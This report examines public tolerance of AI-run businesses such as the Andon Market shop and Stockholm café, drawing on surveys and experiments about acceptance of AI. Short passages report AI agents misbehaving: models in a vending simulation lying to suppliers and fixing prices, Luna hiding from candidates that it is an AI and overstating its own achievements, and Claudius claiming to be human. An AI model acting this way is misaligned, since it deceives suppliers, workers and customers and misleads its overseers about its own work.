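# Would the public tolerate AI-run businesses that obey the law?

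## What an AI-run business is and how the first ones were received

An AI-run business is one in which an artificial intelligence system makes the management decisions, including what to sell, what to charge, whom to hire and how to spend the money. People may own the business and do all of its physical work. Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and Andon Café in Stockholm opened in April 2026 and were two of the earliest that anyone could walk into. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI systems behave when they run real operations, set up both. Their managers are AI agents, which are language models like those behind chatbots, connected to tools such as email, a phone line, a web browser and a payment card so that they can keep acting for months.

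Neither business had turned a profit when reporters last published its figures. Lukas Petersson, who founded Andon Labs with Axel Backlund, still expects companies without human managers to spread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported his guesses that they are zero years away for a vending machine operation, about two for a retailer like Walmart and perhaps five for health care. Petersson has a company to promote, but if his guesses are even roughly right, competence will soon stop being the main obstacle and public attitudes will matter more. Customers could shop elsewhere, campaigners could organise against AI-run businesses and legislators could ban them. Showing that an AI can run a shop doesn't settle whether people would do any of this to a business that obeys the law.

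This report assumes that an AI-run business obeys the law, but current agents do not always do so. Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending machine market, which AI developers use to test their models. *What happens when AI runs a store*, an article in the technology newsletter Sources, reports that in this simulation Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, lied to suppliers, invented competitors' quotes and fixed prices with rival agents far more often than other leading models did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost none of this and won by charging less. A shop that fixed prices would face ordinary law enforcement, so the harder question is how the public would respond to one that breaks no law.

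### Who decides, who owns, who works and who answers

In an AI-assisted business, people make the management decisions and use AI as a tool. A shopkeeper who sets prices after asking a chatbot for suggestions runs an AI-assisted shop. If an AI agent sets the prices, picks the stock and chooses the staff while the shopkeeper reads the accounts once a month, the shop is AI-run. Four questions help to tell such cases apart: who makes the decisions, who owns the business, who does the physical work, and who is legally responsible.

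Whether a business is AI-run depends on who makes the decisions, which can be unclear because owners usually keep some power of approval. If a person can block purchases above a set sum, the agent is still making the choices. But if the agent must ask a person about everything, and that person often changes the answer, the person is in effect the manager. A reasonable test is who makes the initial proposals and how often people alter them, which is much more informative than who signs the final approval.

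The owners of a business take its profit and can close it. People can own all of an AI-run business, as they do with Andon Market. Luna, the agent that manages the shop, told Sherwood News that Andon Labs Inc. owns all of it. Whether people or robots do the physical work has little to do with who is in charge. A café with human baristas can be AI-run, and a warehouse full of robots isn't AI-run if its managers are human.

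The legal question is the least visible to customers. Somebody has to sign the lease, open the bank account and employ the staff, and the law puts duties on owners and directors regardless of what software they use. A person who signs and answers for a business while an AI makes its decisions is a human front. That person might be an attentive owner or little more than a name on a form, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which.

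People can object to one of the four answers but be content with the rest. A job applicant may mind taking orders from software but not care who owns it. A customer with a broken mug mainly wants somebody who can authorise a refund.

### What counts as resistance

Avoidance is the mildest form of resistance. Individual customers choose another seller on their own, and the business may never learn why. A boycott is an organised refusal to buy, meant to change or punish a business, so people must know about the business, agree on a grievance and act together.

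Some opponents want the business to tell customers, workers or the public when an AI is acting or deciding. A disclosure rule lets the business keep operating, although the notice may reduce sales or deter some job applicants. Opponents who demand a ban go furthest, because they want the state to close the business or require that people manage it. A ban would also stop willing customers from buying from an AI-run business.

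Tolerating a business means letting it operate without trying to stop it, whether or not one would buy from it. A vegetarian can tolerate a butcher's shop without buying anything there, while someone who has ordered from a cheap online seller for years may still sign a petition for a law that would shut it down. An AI-run shop could therefore go bankrupt in a town where nobody wants it banned, or have plenty of customers and still close because of voters who never shopped there. Evidence of tolerance has to come from whether people try to stop the shop, or say they would, rather than from its sales.

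### Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in Cow Hollow, an upscale district of San Francisco, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to turn a profit. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, puts the rent at $7,500 a month. Luna first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost less to use than Anthropic's best model at the time. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by early December 2026 a screen in the shop named a much newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

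NBC News gives the fullest account of who did what in *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, which is based on documents and interviews with the founders, the staff and Luna.

| Task | Luna's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Signed up for internet, waste collection and a security system | Andon Labs signed the lease |
| Money | Spends within a cap of about $100,000 | Andon Labs opened the accounts and approves significant purchases |
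| Goods | Chose the stock, haggled with suppliers, set the prices | Staff unpack and shelve it |
| Hiring | Wrote the advertisement, held the interviews, made the choice | Andon Labs is the legal employer |
| Daily running | Sends instructions and checks still images from a security camera | Staff greet customers, clean and handle stock |

Judged by where proposals start, Luna does most of the buying and hiring, but people carry out the legal acts. In an email to NBC News, Luna listed signing the lease among its achievements. An Andon Labs employee corrected this, explaining that some documents need a pen and a notary. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna's published description of its job, says that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to "the Board" when its tools fail or the strategy is unclear. Given the claim about the lease, Luna's description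 of itself deserves less weight than the accounts of the people around it.

The shop opened on 10 April 2026 with candles, board games, books, granola and sweatshirts bearing a smiling moon that Luna had designed. The goods have no price tags. To learn a price or pay, a customer picks up a corded telephone and talks to Luna, which enters the sale on a tablet. The arrangement isn't technically necessary, but Sources reports that Andon Labs wants visitors to experience paying an AI.

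Many of the mistakes were comic. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently after trouble with a drop-down menu. It told a reporter by telephone about the tea it had ordered, then emailed minutes later to say the shop sold no tea. Scheduling errors did more damage, forcing the shop to close for three days in late April.

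Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed, and more than 100 people applied. It interviewed about 20 over Google Meet with its camera off. *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) reports that some candidates received an offer after about three minutes, and that Luna turned down people with computer science backgrounds because they lacked retail experience. The founders say they watched and did not intervene.

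Luna told candidates that it was an AI if they asked, but otherwise did not always mention it. When an Andon Labs employee asked why, Luna replied that putting this in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". RetailWire, a trade publication, called the silence a possible breach of ethics. One woman who got a job told Sources that Luna had identified itself only towards the end of the call, which she found jarring. Any manager, human or artificial, that has a target to meet and expects disclosure to drive people away would have the same motive to withhold it, so voluntary disclosure looks fragile.

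In its first two weeks, Luna spent about $15,000 on stock and took about $2,000 in sales, according to the founders' figures in Leib. The New York Times reported a loss of $13,000 since opening. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a September report by the local news site SFGate, whose writer found $60,000 left of the original $100,000. The writer blamed the cost of running the AI model, which far exceeded revenue. Five months' rent alone comes to $37,500, and the shop also had to pay for wages and stock, so the $40,000 drop probably leaves out some costs. The screen in KQED's December photograph shows $26,247.21 without a label. If this is the balance, nearly three-quarters of the money had gone in eight months, but it could equally be a running total of sales.

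Luna sold candles and other expensive odds and ends on a street of boutiques, and customers had to use a telephone to buy a bar of soap. A human manager who made the same choices might have done no better, so the losses do not show that customers reject AI management.

### The dismissal of August 2026

In mid-August Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, an AI boss had fired a human employee for the first time. News outlets around the world repeated the claim in headlines, but the sequence of events makes it much weaker.

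Luna wrote a staff handbook days before it hired the employee. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by the technology publication The Decoder, the handbook set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and dismissal for further lateness. The employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and opened the shop 68 minutes late on one shift when working alone. Luna logged six of those late arrivals. It had lost track of its own handbook, a common failing in agents that must retain knowledge over months.

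There were other problems besides lateness. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, retells an episode from Andon Labs' own write-up in which the employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its answer, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the shop unattended. Over several months, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action.

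People at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Only then did it recommend parting ways, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Staff at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the worker the news in a conversation, which meant a human had to do it, according to Pirate Wires (2026), a technology and politics publication. Luna then quickly proposed a replacement, a candidate who had missed the scheduled interview.

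People started the review and approved its result, and a person delivered it. Luna supplied the policy, the incomplete record and the recommendation. If a business is AI-run where the AI starts the proposals, Andon Market is AI-run in its buying and hiring and closer to AI-assisted in its firing. Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Petersson also told Inc. magazine, in remarks that Barmann quotes, that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless in pursuit of goals, and that people may not want to live with such managers. The two remarks are consistent if Luna was lenient because it forgot things, since better memory would remove that leniency.

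The legal arrangement also made this a milder case, because Andon Labs employs the staff itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The company says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. As The Next Web points out, an ordinary employer using the same software might offer none of this.

### The Stockholm café, the vending machines and Pion

Andon Café, run by an AI agent called Mona, opened on 18 April 2026 in Vasastan, in central Stockholm. Mona runs on Google's Gemini model. According to Business Today (2026), the agent found the coffee beans, set the menu prices, hired the staff, kept the accounts and applied for the food permits. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes human baristas making and serving the coffee on Mona's orders.

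Mona, like Luna, had a poor grasp of the physical place. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' report on the first weeks. The agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled, the agent bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and named it the Hall of Shame.

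By May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink but had less than $5,000 of its starting budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. In mid-August Pirate Wires still listed the café among Andon Labs' current experiments.

The AI is less visible to customers at the café than at the San Francisco shop. Andon Market had a chalkboard outside announcing the first AI-run store, and customers there have to talk to Luna to pay. In Stockholm, customers order from a barista, and Business Today says most of them drink their coffee and leave without learning that the manager is an AI. The article gives no basis for this claim. If the claim is right, the café's sales show that an AI can run a place people are willing to buy from, but they are almost no evidence of whether those people would mind that an AI runs it.

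Both ventures grew out of vending machines. In Project Vend, which Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, an agent called Claudius managed a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. At first it lost money, said it was a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. With a newer model and better tools for tracking stock and customers, it had few loss-making weeks. Petersson told the Fortune conference in June 2026 that humans could hardly do much better at this job. But Anthropic concluded in its review that the agents still needed substantial human support, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. A similar machine at the Wall Street Journal went bankrupt after reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock.

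Vending machines and online shops don't need shop assistants, which makes a company with no people in it more feasible. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that gives agents email, a telephone, banking and a browser so that they can run any company. A company without staff would still have paperwork. Luna depends on three separate outside services for payments, the till and personnel records, and people at Andon Labs had to open its bank and email accounts before it could trade. An online business would need most of the same accounts, and somebody would have to hold them. Pion matters to the public response mainly because it would let people with no interest in research set up such businesses, perhaps without telling customers that an AI runs them.

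### How people responded

The founders say the public reaction to the shop was mixed. Some people told them that AI has no place in such a role, and others found the visit funny. Customers' remarks to reporters were also mixed. Sara Zaré, who runs a clinic across the street, bought some granola bars and found the voice on the telephone "too AI-y". A visitor from Sydney told the New York Times that AI was on balance good for society because it removes tedious jobs. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found both confusion and curiosity. A staff member told Sources that the most consistent thing customers do is haggle with Luna.

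Some complaints were about the service. John Torous and Jill Noorily, of the psychiatry division of a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs in June while Luna was offline. The employee on duty wasn't authorized to take any payment. About two weeks of emails followed, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken. This is a performance objection, meaning opposition to AI because it does the work badly, and it should fade as the work improves.

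Petr Lebedev, the shop's first customer, raised a principle objection, which is opposition to AI in a role however well it does the work. Lebedev told NBC News that technology ought to help people flourish, not boss them around, and wished for more democratic control over powerful AI companies. Better stock and a faster till would not address those concerns. Lebedev did not avoid the shop, though, and bought a book and got on well enough with Luna to negotiate a free sweatshirt worth about $70.

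None of this measures how the general public would behave. Visitors came to Andon Market because an AI ran it, and people who disliked the idea could stay away. The novelty also wore off. The SFGate reporter found nobody else in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon in September. When a writer from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum spoke to a clerk about an hour into a shift, two people had come in, and both had taken free pins and stickers and left without buying anything.

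Workers disagreed more sharply than customers did. Felix Johnson, whom Luna hired as store lead, told the New York Times that technology booms had mostly been bad for San Francisco and called the city a cultural ghost town. Johnson took the job anyway, at $24 an hour without health benefits, and laughed about the double standard. The clerk who spoke to IEEE Spectrum called Luna a decent manager, generous about time off, but said the job was almost like running the store yourself alongside an AI with a checklist. After the dismissal, a colleague told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that the fired worker had been unreliable. According to ynet's *לראשונה* (2026), an Israeli news report on the same dismissal, other employees called work under the agent nauseating and disgusting. The shop had three employees before the dismissal, so either view may belong to a single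 person. A human company also guaranteed all of their wages, which makes it easier to like a manager that forgets things.

Luna's monitoring of the staff drew criticism too. The agent saw an employee using a phone during a quiet hour in a still image, and it tightened the handbook's rules on phones. Petersson, the founder, told NBC News that this felt dystopian. Human managers also watch cameras and write rules about phones, often lawfully, so Petersson's discomfort suggests that some people judge the same act more harshly when an AI does it.

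The strongest reaction came from the artist who painted Luna's moon on the shop wall, who did not know at first that the client was an AI and had to confront it to find out. The painter called the experience demoralising, said it had felt a bit like a scam, and asked NBC News for anonymity for fear that Luna might retaliate. The painter opposes AI on environmental grounds and avoids using it, yet finished the job. Willison saw a similar problem in Stockholm, and criticised the effect of Mona's errors on outsiders such as suppliers and the police. Customers can walk out of a shop they dislike, but suppliers and officials have to deal with an agent's emails, and often learn late or never that an AI sent them.

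The press mostly treated the shop as a curiosity, and often as a stunt. Barmann saw no clear purpose in it beyond marketing for Andon Labs, but conceded that it might foreshadow ordinary businesses. SFGate's writer complained that people still rubber-stamp the agent's decisions. Reporters also covered conduct that might go unnoticed under a human manager. Luna paid Johnson $2 an hour more than the two women it had hired, citing his greater experience. The local news site SFist ran the story under a headline about an AI paying female employees less, though experience can be a lawful reason for a difference in pay.

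Official attention has been light. Sweden's labour protection authorities inspected the café and it passed, though the only source for this is what Petersson told Fortune. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists Andon Market twice in its database of AI incidents. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) covers the opening, and *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) covers the dismissal. An AI system wrote the summary of the dismissal, and the OECD states that the database does not represent its official views, so the entries reflect press coverage more than any regulator's judgement.

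By December some advocates were warning about "robo-bosses", KQED reports. None of these accounts describes a picket, an organised boycott or an order to close either venture. News reports can miss a small protest, and even a complete absence of protest would be weak evidence of tolerance. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders say they do not want to build a chain of AI-run shops and are acting because they believe this future is coming regardless. Campaigners have little to gain from fighting one loss-making gift shop whose owners invite debate. They would have more reason to target a profitable chain that took trade from its neighbours and did not disclose that AI ran it.

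## Why people object: poor performance or AI in charge at all

A profitable AI-run chain would presumably have stopped making mistakes such as sending customers broken mugs. Objections to its performance would therefore be weaker, but objections to AI being in charge at all would be as strong as ever. Whether resistance to AI-run businesses fades as AI improves depends largely on which objection people hold.

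People's stated reasons are only a rough guide to why they object. Someone who complains that an AI can't judge a job applicant might stop objecting once it can, or might object for another reason. A better method is to ask people to suppose that the AI does the job better than a person would, and see whether they still object. Researchers have tried this with occupations, single decisions and individual AI products, but not with whole companies. This section therefore uses the studies they have done as indirect evidence about an AI-run business, which combines many occupations and decisions under one AI manager.

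### How 940 occupations fared

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School used this method in *Performance or Principle*, a working paper from October 2025. They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated a sample of these occupations twice, first considering AI as it was then and afterwards imagining an AI that could outperform humans at the job and cost less. The survey produced 23,570 ratings, ten per participant and about 25 per occupation, so the figures for all the occupations together are much more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

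Participants supported automating 30% of the occupations with the AI of 2025, and 58% with the better and cheaper AI. They dropped their resistance to automating jobs such as clerk, transportation planner and data entry keyer, but not jobs such as clergy, childcare worker and therapist. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is due to concerns about AI's performance. Their design may slightly favour this conclusion, because a second question that stresses how good the AI has become invites a more favourable answer, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the share nearly doubled.

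The percentages are shares of occupations, not of people. The public can support automating an occupation overall even if a large minority objects, so the 58% does not mean that most Americans would accept AI in any job where it did well.

Public acceptance of automation also differed from what AI could do. In jobs such as cashier and conveyor operator, people would accept more automation than AI could yet deliver. In others, such as school psychologist and fraud examiner, people rejected AI even though it was capable enough. A single AI-run shop could face both reactions, since it would need a cashier and eventually something like a fraud examiner.

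### Repugnance

Even when AI outperformed humans at lower cost, 42% of the occupations lacked public support for automation. To find out how much of the opposition rested on principle, Friis and Riley measured repugnance, an idea the economist Alvin Roth applied to markets in his 2007 article *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*. Roth calls a transaction repugnant if some people want to take part in it and others, who aren't involved, want to stop them.

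Almost every country lets people donate a kidney but forbids them to sell one. Californians voted in 1998 to ban the sale of horse meat for human consumption, though anyone who objected to eating it could already choose not to. Repugnance can fade, as it did with charging interest on loans, which the medieval church condemned.

If customers avoid a business, it can cut its prices or improve its service. These changes do little to reduce repugnance, because the people who object may not be customers. The public could therefore demand a ban on an AI-run shop it found repugnant, however well the shop treated its customers.

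Friis and Riley's 1-to-7 scale differs slightly from Roth's idea. It measures how far people think that using AI in an occupation is inherently wrong, whatever the benefits. It draws on concerns about human dignity and betrayal, and on the belief that some things should never be allowed. A person could give AI clergy the top score without trying to stop other people's churches from using them. Roth nevertheless saw the connection, and posted the abstract and some of the scores under the title *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). The public found automation morally repugnant in 12% of occupations.

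| Most repugnant | Score | Least repugnant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Care and faith explain only part of this list. Athletes are on it presumably because people watch sport to see other people compete. Judges are more relevant to AI-run businesses because they have authority over others, and a manager who hires and dismisses staff has some of that authority too. But managers also buy advertising and plan deliveries, and people mind AI very little in similar jobs, such as search marketing strategist and transportation planner. The public may well care about a few of an AI manager's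 decisions but not most of them.

The scores also concern AI doing the work rather than running the business. In an AI-run nursery, human carers could look after the children while the AI set the fees and the staff rota. Parents might also dislike that arrangement, but the 5.86 for childcare workers doesn't show that they would.

If all the repugnant occupations are among the 42% without support, then in roughly 30% of occupations people did not want a superior AI but did not find the idea repugnant. Some participants may have doubted that AI could ever be better at these jobs. If so, a real demonstration might persuade them even though a sentence in a survey did not.

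### Opponents whom proof would not move

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of four studies, seems at first to contradict Friis and Riley. The researchers began with American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that they moralised AI about as much as genetically modified food and vaccines, which have long faced moral opposition. According to the researchers' summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), there were 69,890 headlines, and the sharpest rise came in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. But journalists may exaggerate the public's feelings in headlines.

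The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents said their views wouldn't change even if the AI proved safe and beneficial. Psychologists call this consequence insensitivity and treat it as a sign of moral conviction, since someone weighing harms against benefits should object less as the benefits grow. Most opponents also thought that using AI in this way a little was as wrong as using it a lot, and that it was wrong for everyone everywhere.

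These results are compatible with the 58%, because Friis and Riley reported the views of all respondents, while the finding about proof concerns only opponents. Suppose 44% of people oppose some use of AI, the highest figure in the study, and three-quarters of them would never change their minds. Those firm opponents would make up 33% of the public, and the other 67% could still move a job from unsupported to supported as AI improved. Where only 6% object, firm opponents would have little effect on the results of a survey of the whole public. *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026), an essay by one of the researchers, also stresses in its introduction that the people who moralise AI are a minority, though a loud one.

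The two papers still differ on how far principled opposition extends. Friis and Riley describe a sharp moral boundary around a few occupations. The moralisation researchers found that a single underlying attitude best explained people's answers about every use, so a person who condemned AI art would tend to condemn AI legal tools too. Both findings could be right if a minority dislikes AI nearly everywhere and a much larger group dislikes it only in roles such as clergy and childcare. In that case, few people would oppose an AI-run hardware shop on principle, but good service wouldn't win those few over.

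These opponents are also hard to recognise because people with moral objections typically defended them in practical terms. Some complaints about an AI's mistakes will therefore continue after the mistakes are fixed, which makes it difficult to tell from customer feedback whether opposition will fade. Some of the performance objections at Andon Market may really have been moral objections.

People's answers about proof they haven't seen are weak evidence, but the researchers also measured behaviour. They brought participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI could benefit them. Each standard deviation increase in earlier moralisation was associated with 42% less use of AI. Few attitude surveys follow people for this long, and the result makes it harder to dismiss the answers as unrelated to how people act. But the task measured whether people would use AI themselves,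 which is closer to avoiding AI than to wanting to stop others from using it.

### AI that advises and AI that decides

*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* suggests that Americans care about the difference between an AI that helps with a firm's accounts and one that runs the firm, even though both might be the same model. Researchers led by a team at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The sample wasn't random, but they set quotas and weighted the answers to match the population.

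Fewer than one in ten respondents would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted AI kept out altogether. The share who would let AI assist but not make the final decision was 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

These answers are far less permissive than those Friis and Riley collected, but the questions were different. Rutgers did not ask people to assume that the AI was better than a human, so its figures combine objections to poor performance with objections to AI being in charge at all. It also chose decisions in which one side has great power over the other. An AI-run shop makes some decisions like this, as when Luna picked its staff after short video calls. The survey doesn't show whether people would want a human to approve much smaller decisions, such as which candles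 to sell.

Using AI does not seem to reassure people much. In the Rutgers survey, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Among daily users, 48% were worried, compared with half of all respondents. Most respondents (59%) supported strict regulation, including majorities of Democrats and Republicans, while 25% preferred minimal regulation. The survey also found that 76% wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers.

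Workers seem most troubled by AI having power over their livelihoods. In a YouGov poll, 61% of American workers said they definitely would not let AI decide whether they or a coworker is laid off. Only 31% said the same about AI assigning their daily tasks and setting their schedule, and among workers who use AI at least daily, 69% would definitely or probably allow it. Luna got scheduling so badly wrong that the shop closed for three days, yet workers resisted it least of the five tasks in the poll. Americans were less receptive when a Quinnipiac University survey asked more bluntly about working for an AI boss. TechSpot reports that 15% would be willing to do so.

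Polls like these cannot show whether autonomy itself puts people off, because the decisions people least want to hand over also tend to have the highest stakes. Experiments can separate autonomy from stakes somewhat better. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from 136 studies (119,358 participants) that compared responses to an AI with responses to a human in the same role. It reports effect sizes (d), which measure the difference between two groups in standard deviations. An effect of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

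On average, people slightly preferred the human (d = −0.15). Acceptance was 0.335 lower when the AI acted with little or no human intervention than when it gave advice that people could ignore. It was 0.475 higher when participants believed the AI was more capable than humans at the task. Together, these effects would make an AI that acts alone but is seen as more capable than people about 0.14 more acceptable than an ordinary AI that only advises. That difference is too small to distinguish from zero, partly because only 21 of the 287 results involved an AI that people thought superior. Still, autonomy itself appears to lower acceptance, and superior ability may be enough to offset this. People who objected to autonomy on principle would not accept it just because the AI performed better.

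Acceptance fell by a further 0.2 for tasks that call for moral judgement, which Li and colleagues say include hiring. It was also 0.376 lower for AI that looked or talked like a human. Andon Labs gave its AI manager a name and a telephone voice, which makes the shop more interesting to visit but could be a mistake for an ordinary retailer.

Fearing autonomous AI doesn't necessarily lead people to support banning it. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) described a fictional assistant called Corion to 254 US adults. About half read that Corion could switch itself on and had abandoned its calculations to read about the wind. The others read that it could do nothing without being turned on. The autonomous version made people see AI in general as more harmful (d = 0.28), but it did not significantly change their support for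 bans, and three further experiments did not alter that conclusion. The bans were on developing advanced AI, so the result is only suggestive for AI-run businesses.

Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, came closer to measuring tolerance. In April 2026 they asked 200 US adults to consider 12 situations at home or in hospital, such as an AI agent raising the alarm when an elderly parent fell, and to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human. Participants rated whether they would seek out the service themselves, and whether they would be glad that it existed for others who wanted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rating for others was 0.20 higher on average, and it was higher in all 12 situations. Even the quarter of participants who rated their own knowledge of AI lowest averaged 0.69 for others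 and 0.45 for themselves.

Some of the gap may reflect need, because a person without elderly parents has no use for a fall alarm. The participants were also keen users of AI, with half using chatbots daily, while 27% of Americans in the Rutgers survey used AI every day. And the agents in these situations helped people but did not manage anybody or compete with a neighbour's business. The gap is good evidence that people can decline an AI service and still want it to be available, but weaker evidence that they would be as tolerant of a company run by AI.

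### Trust in an AI without motives

People may also prefer an AI in charge if they distrust the human alternative. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) told participants about companies that had made either an AI or a human executive responsible for following ethical rules. Each company stood to gain financially from cutting corners. When the company was a bank, participants suspected the AI of ulterior motives much less than the human (3.02 against 4.36 on a 7-point scale). They also rated the bank higher when the AI was responsible (5.24 against 4.21). For sports shoes, milk and T-shirts, the AI also raised people's stated willingness to buy, but the effect was smaller.

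The advantage disappeared when participants compared an AI and a human directly. In the last of the five studies, they rated which would lead to more ethical results on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 47 for applying existing rules and 34 for deciding what the rules should be. Both are below the midpoint, so people leaned towards the human even for applying existing rules. An AI manager would spend much of its time on questions that existing rules don't cover, where the preference for a human was stronger.

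The trust also depends on the belief that an AI has nothing to gain, but Luna had orders to turn a profit, and its owner would keep the money. When Nyilasy and colleagues told participants that the compliance officer had previously put money before ethics, willingness to buy fell by 1.36 points when the officer was an AI and 1.34 when it was a human. An AI-run business caught cheating should therefore expect no more forgiveness than any other. An AI-run business that applied the same published refund policy to every customer might still be trusted more, at least on refunds, than a shop whose manager earns a bonus.

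### Opinion since 2022

Public opinion has not warmed as AI has improved, which suggests that most objections are not about performance. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, through three years of rapid progress.

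In Switzerland, acceptance of decisions by AI also fell around the time ChatGPT appeared. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022 and about 1,500 in the summer of 2023 about seven decisions, including spotting fake news, hiring, and releasing prisoners. Averaged over the seven, the share who found a decision by AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. These figures are more than three years old and predate AI agents that can run a shop, so they are better evidence of how people react to a sudden advance in AI than of what the Swiss think today.

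Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) is more recent and fits less well with the view that resistance fades as AI improves. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in the last year, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. Yet Americans also think AI has become more capable. Since 2023, the share who say it performs worse than people has dropped by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Hiring recommendations were the only task for which that share hardly changed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly found in March that use of AI was rising while opinion of it was getting worse.

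People's opinion of AI in general and their acceptance of a particular AI service can change independently. In experiments, reluctance to accept AI has shrunk slightly over the years. Opinion also depends partly on politics. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Both groups were judging the same technology, so its performance can't explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions.

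Fear for jobs probably explains more of the cooling. In the Gallup survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Pew asked about the next 20 years, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. This objection doesn't fit well under either poor performance or AI being in charge at all. People who hold it may have nothing against an AI manager, and might accept one if displaced workers easily found good jobs. But improving the AI will not reassure them, because a more capable AI can replace more people. They would have more reason to object to a profitable AI-run company with no employees than to a loss-making gift shop that still needs human staff.

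## Why dating differs from finance

People might object to an AI-run company in any trade because they fear for jobs, but other objections depend on what the company sells. In a 2019 marketing experiment, three years before ChatGPT appeared, people avoided an algorithm's advice about dating but treated its advice about money much like a person's.

### The advertising experiment

Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann placed four advertisements on Facebook, two for dating advice and two for financial advice, according to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020). In each pair, one adviser was a human and the other an algorithm. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reports that the click rate for dating advice was 2.1% for the human and 0.5% for the algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treat as no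 real difference.

Their explanation is that people prefer humans for tasks they see as subjective, meaning open to interpretation and dependent on opinion or intuition. People think machines can be logical but can't feel, so they expect algorithms to do these tasks badly. Participants thought algorithms were better than human experts at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners. The objection is about performance, but evidence that the algorithm did better than people was less convincing when the task seemed subjective.

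How subjective a task seems can change, though. In a follow-up, the researchers ran two advertisements for the same algorithmic dating advice. One was neutral, and the other claimed that "using objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose who to date". More people clicked on the second advertisement.

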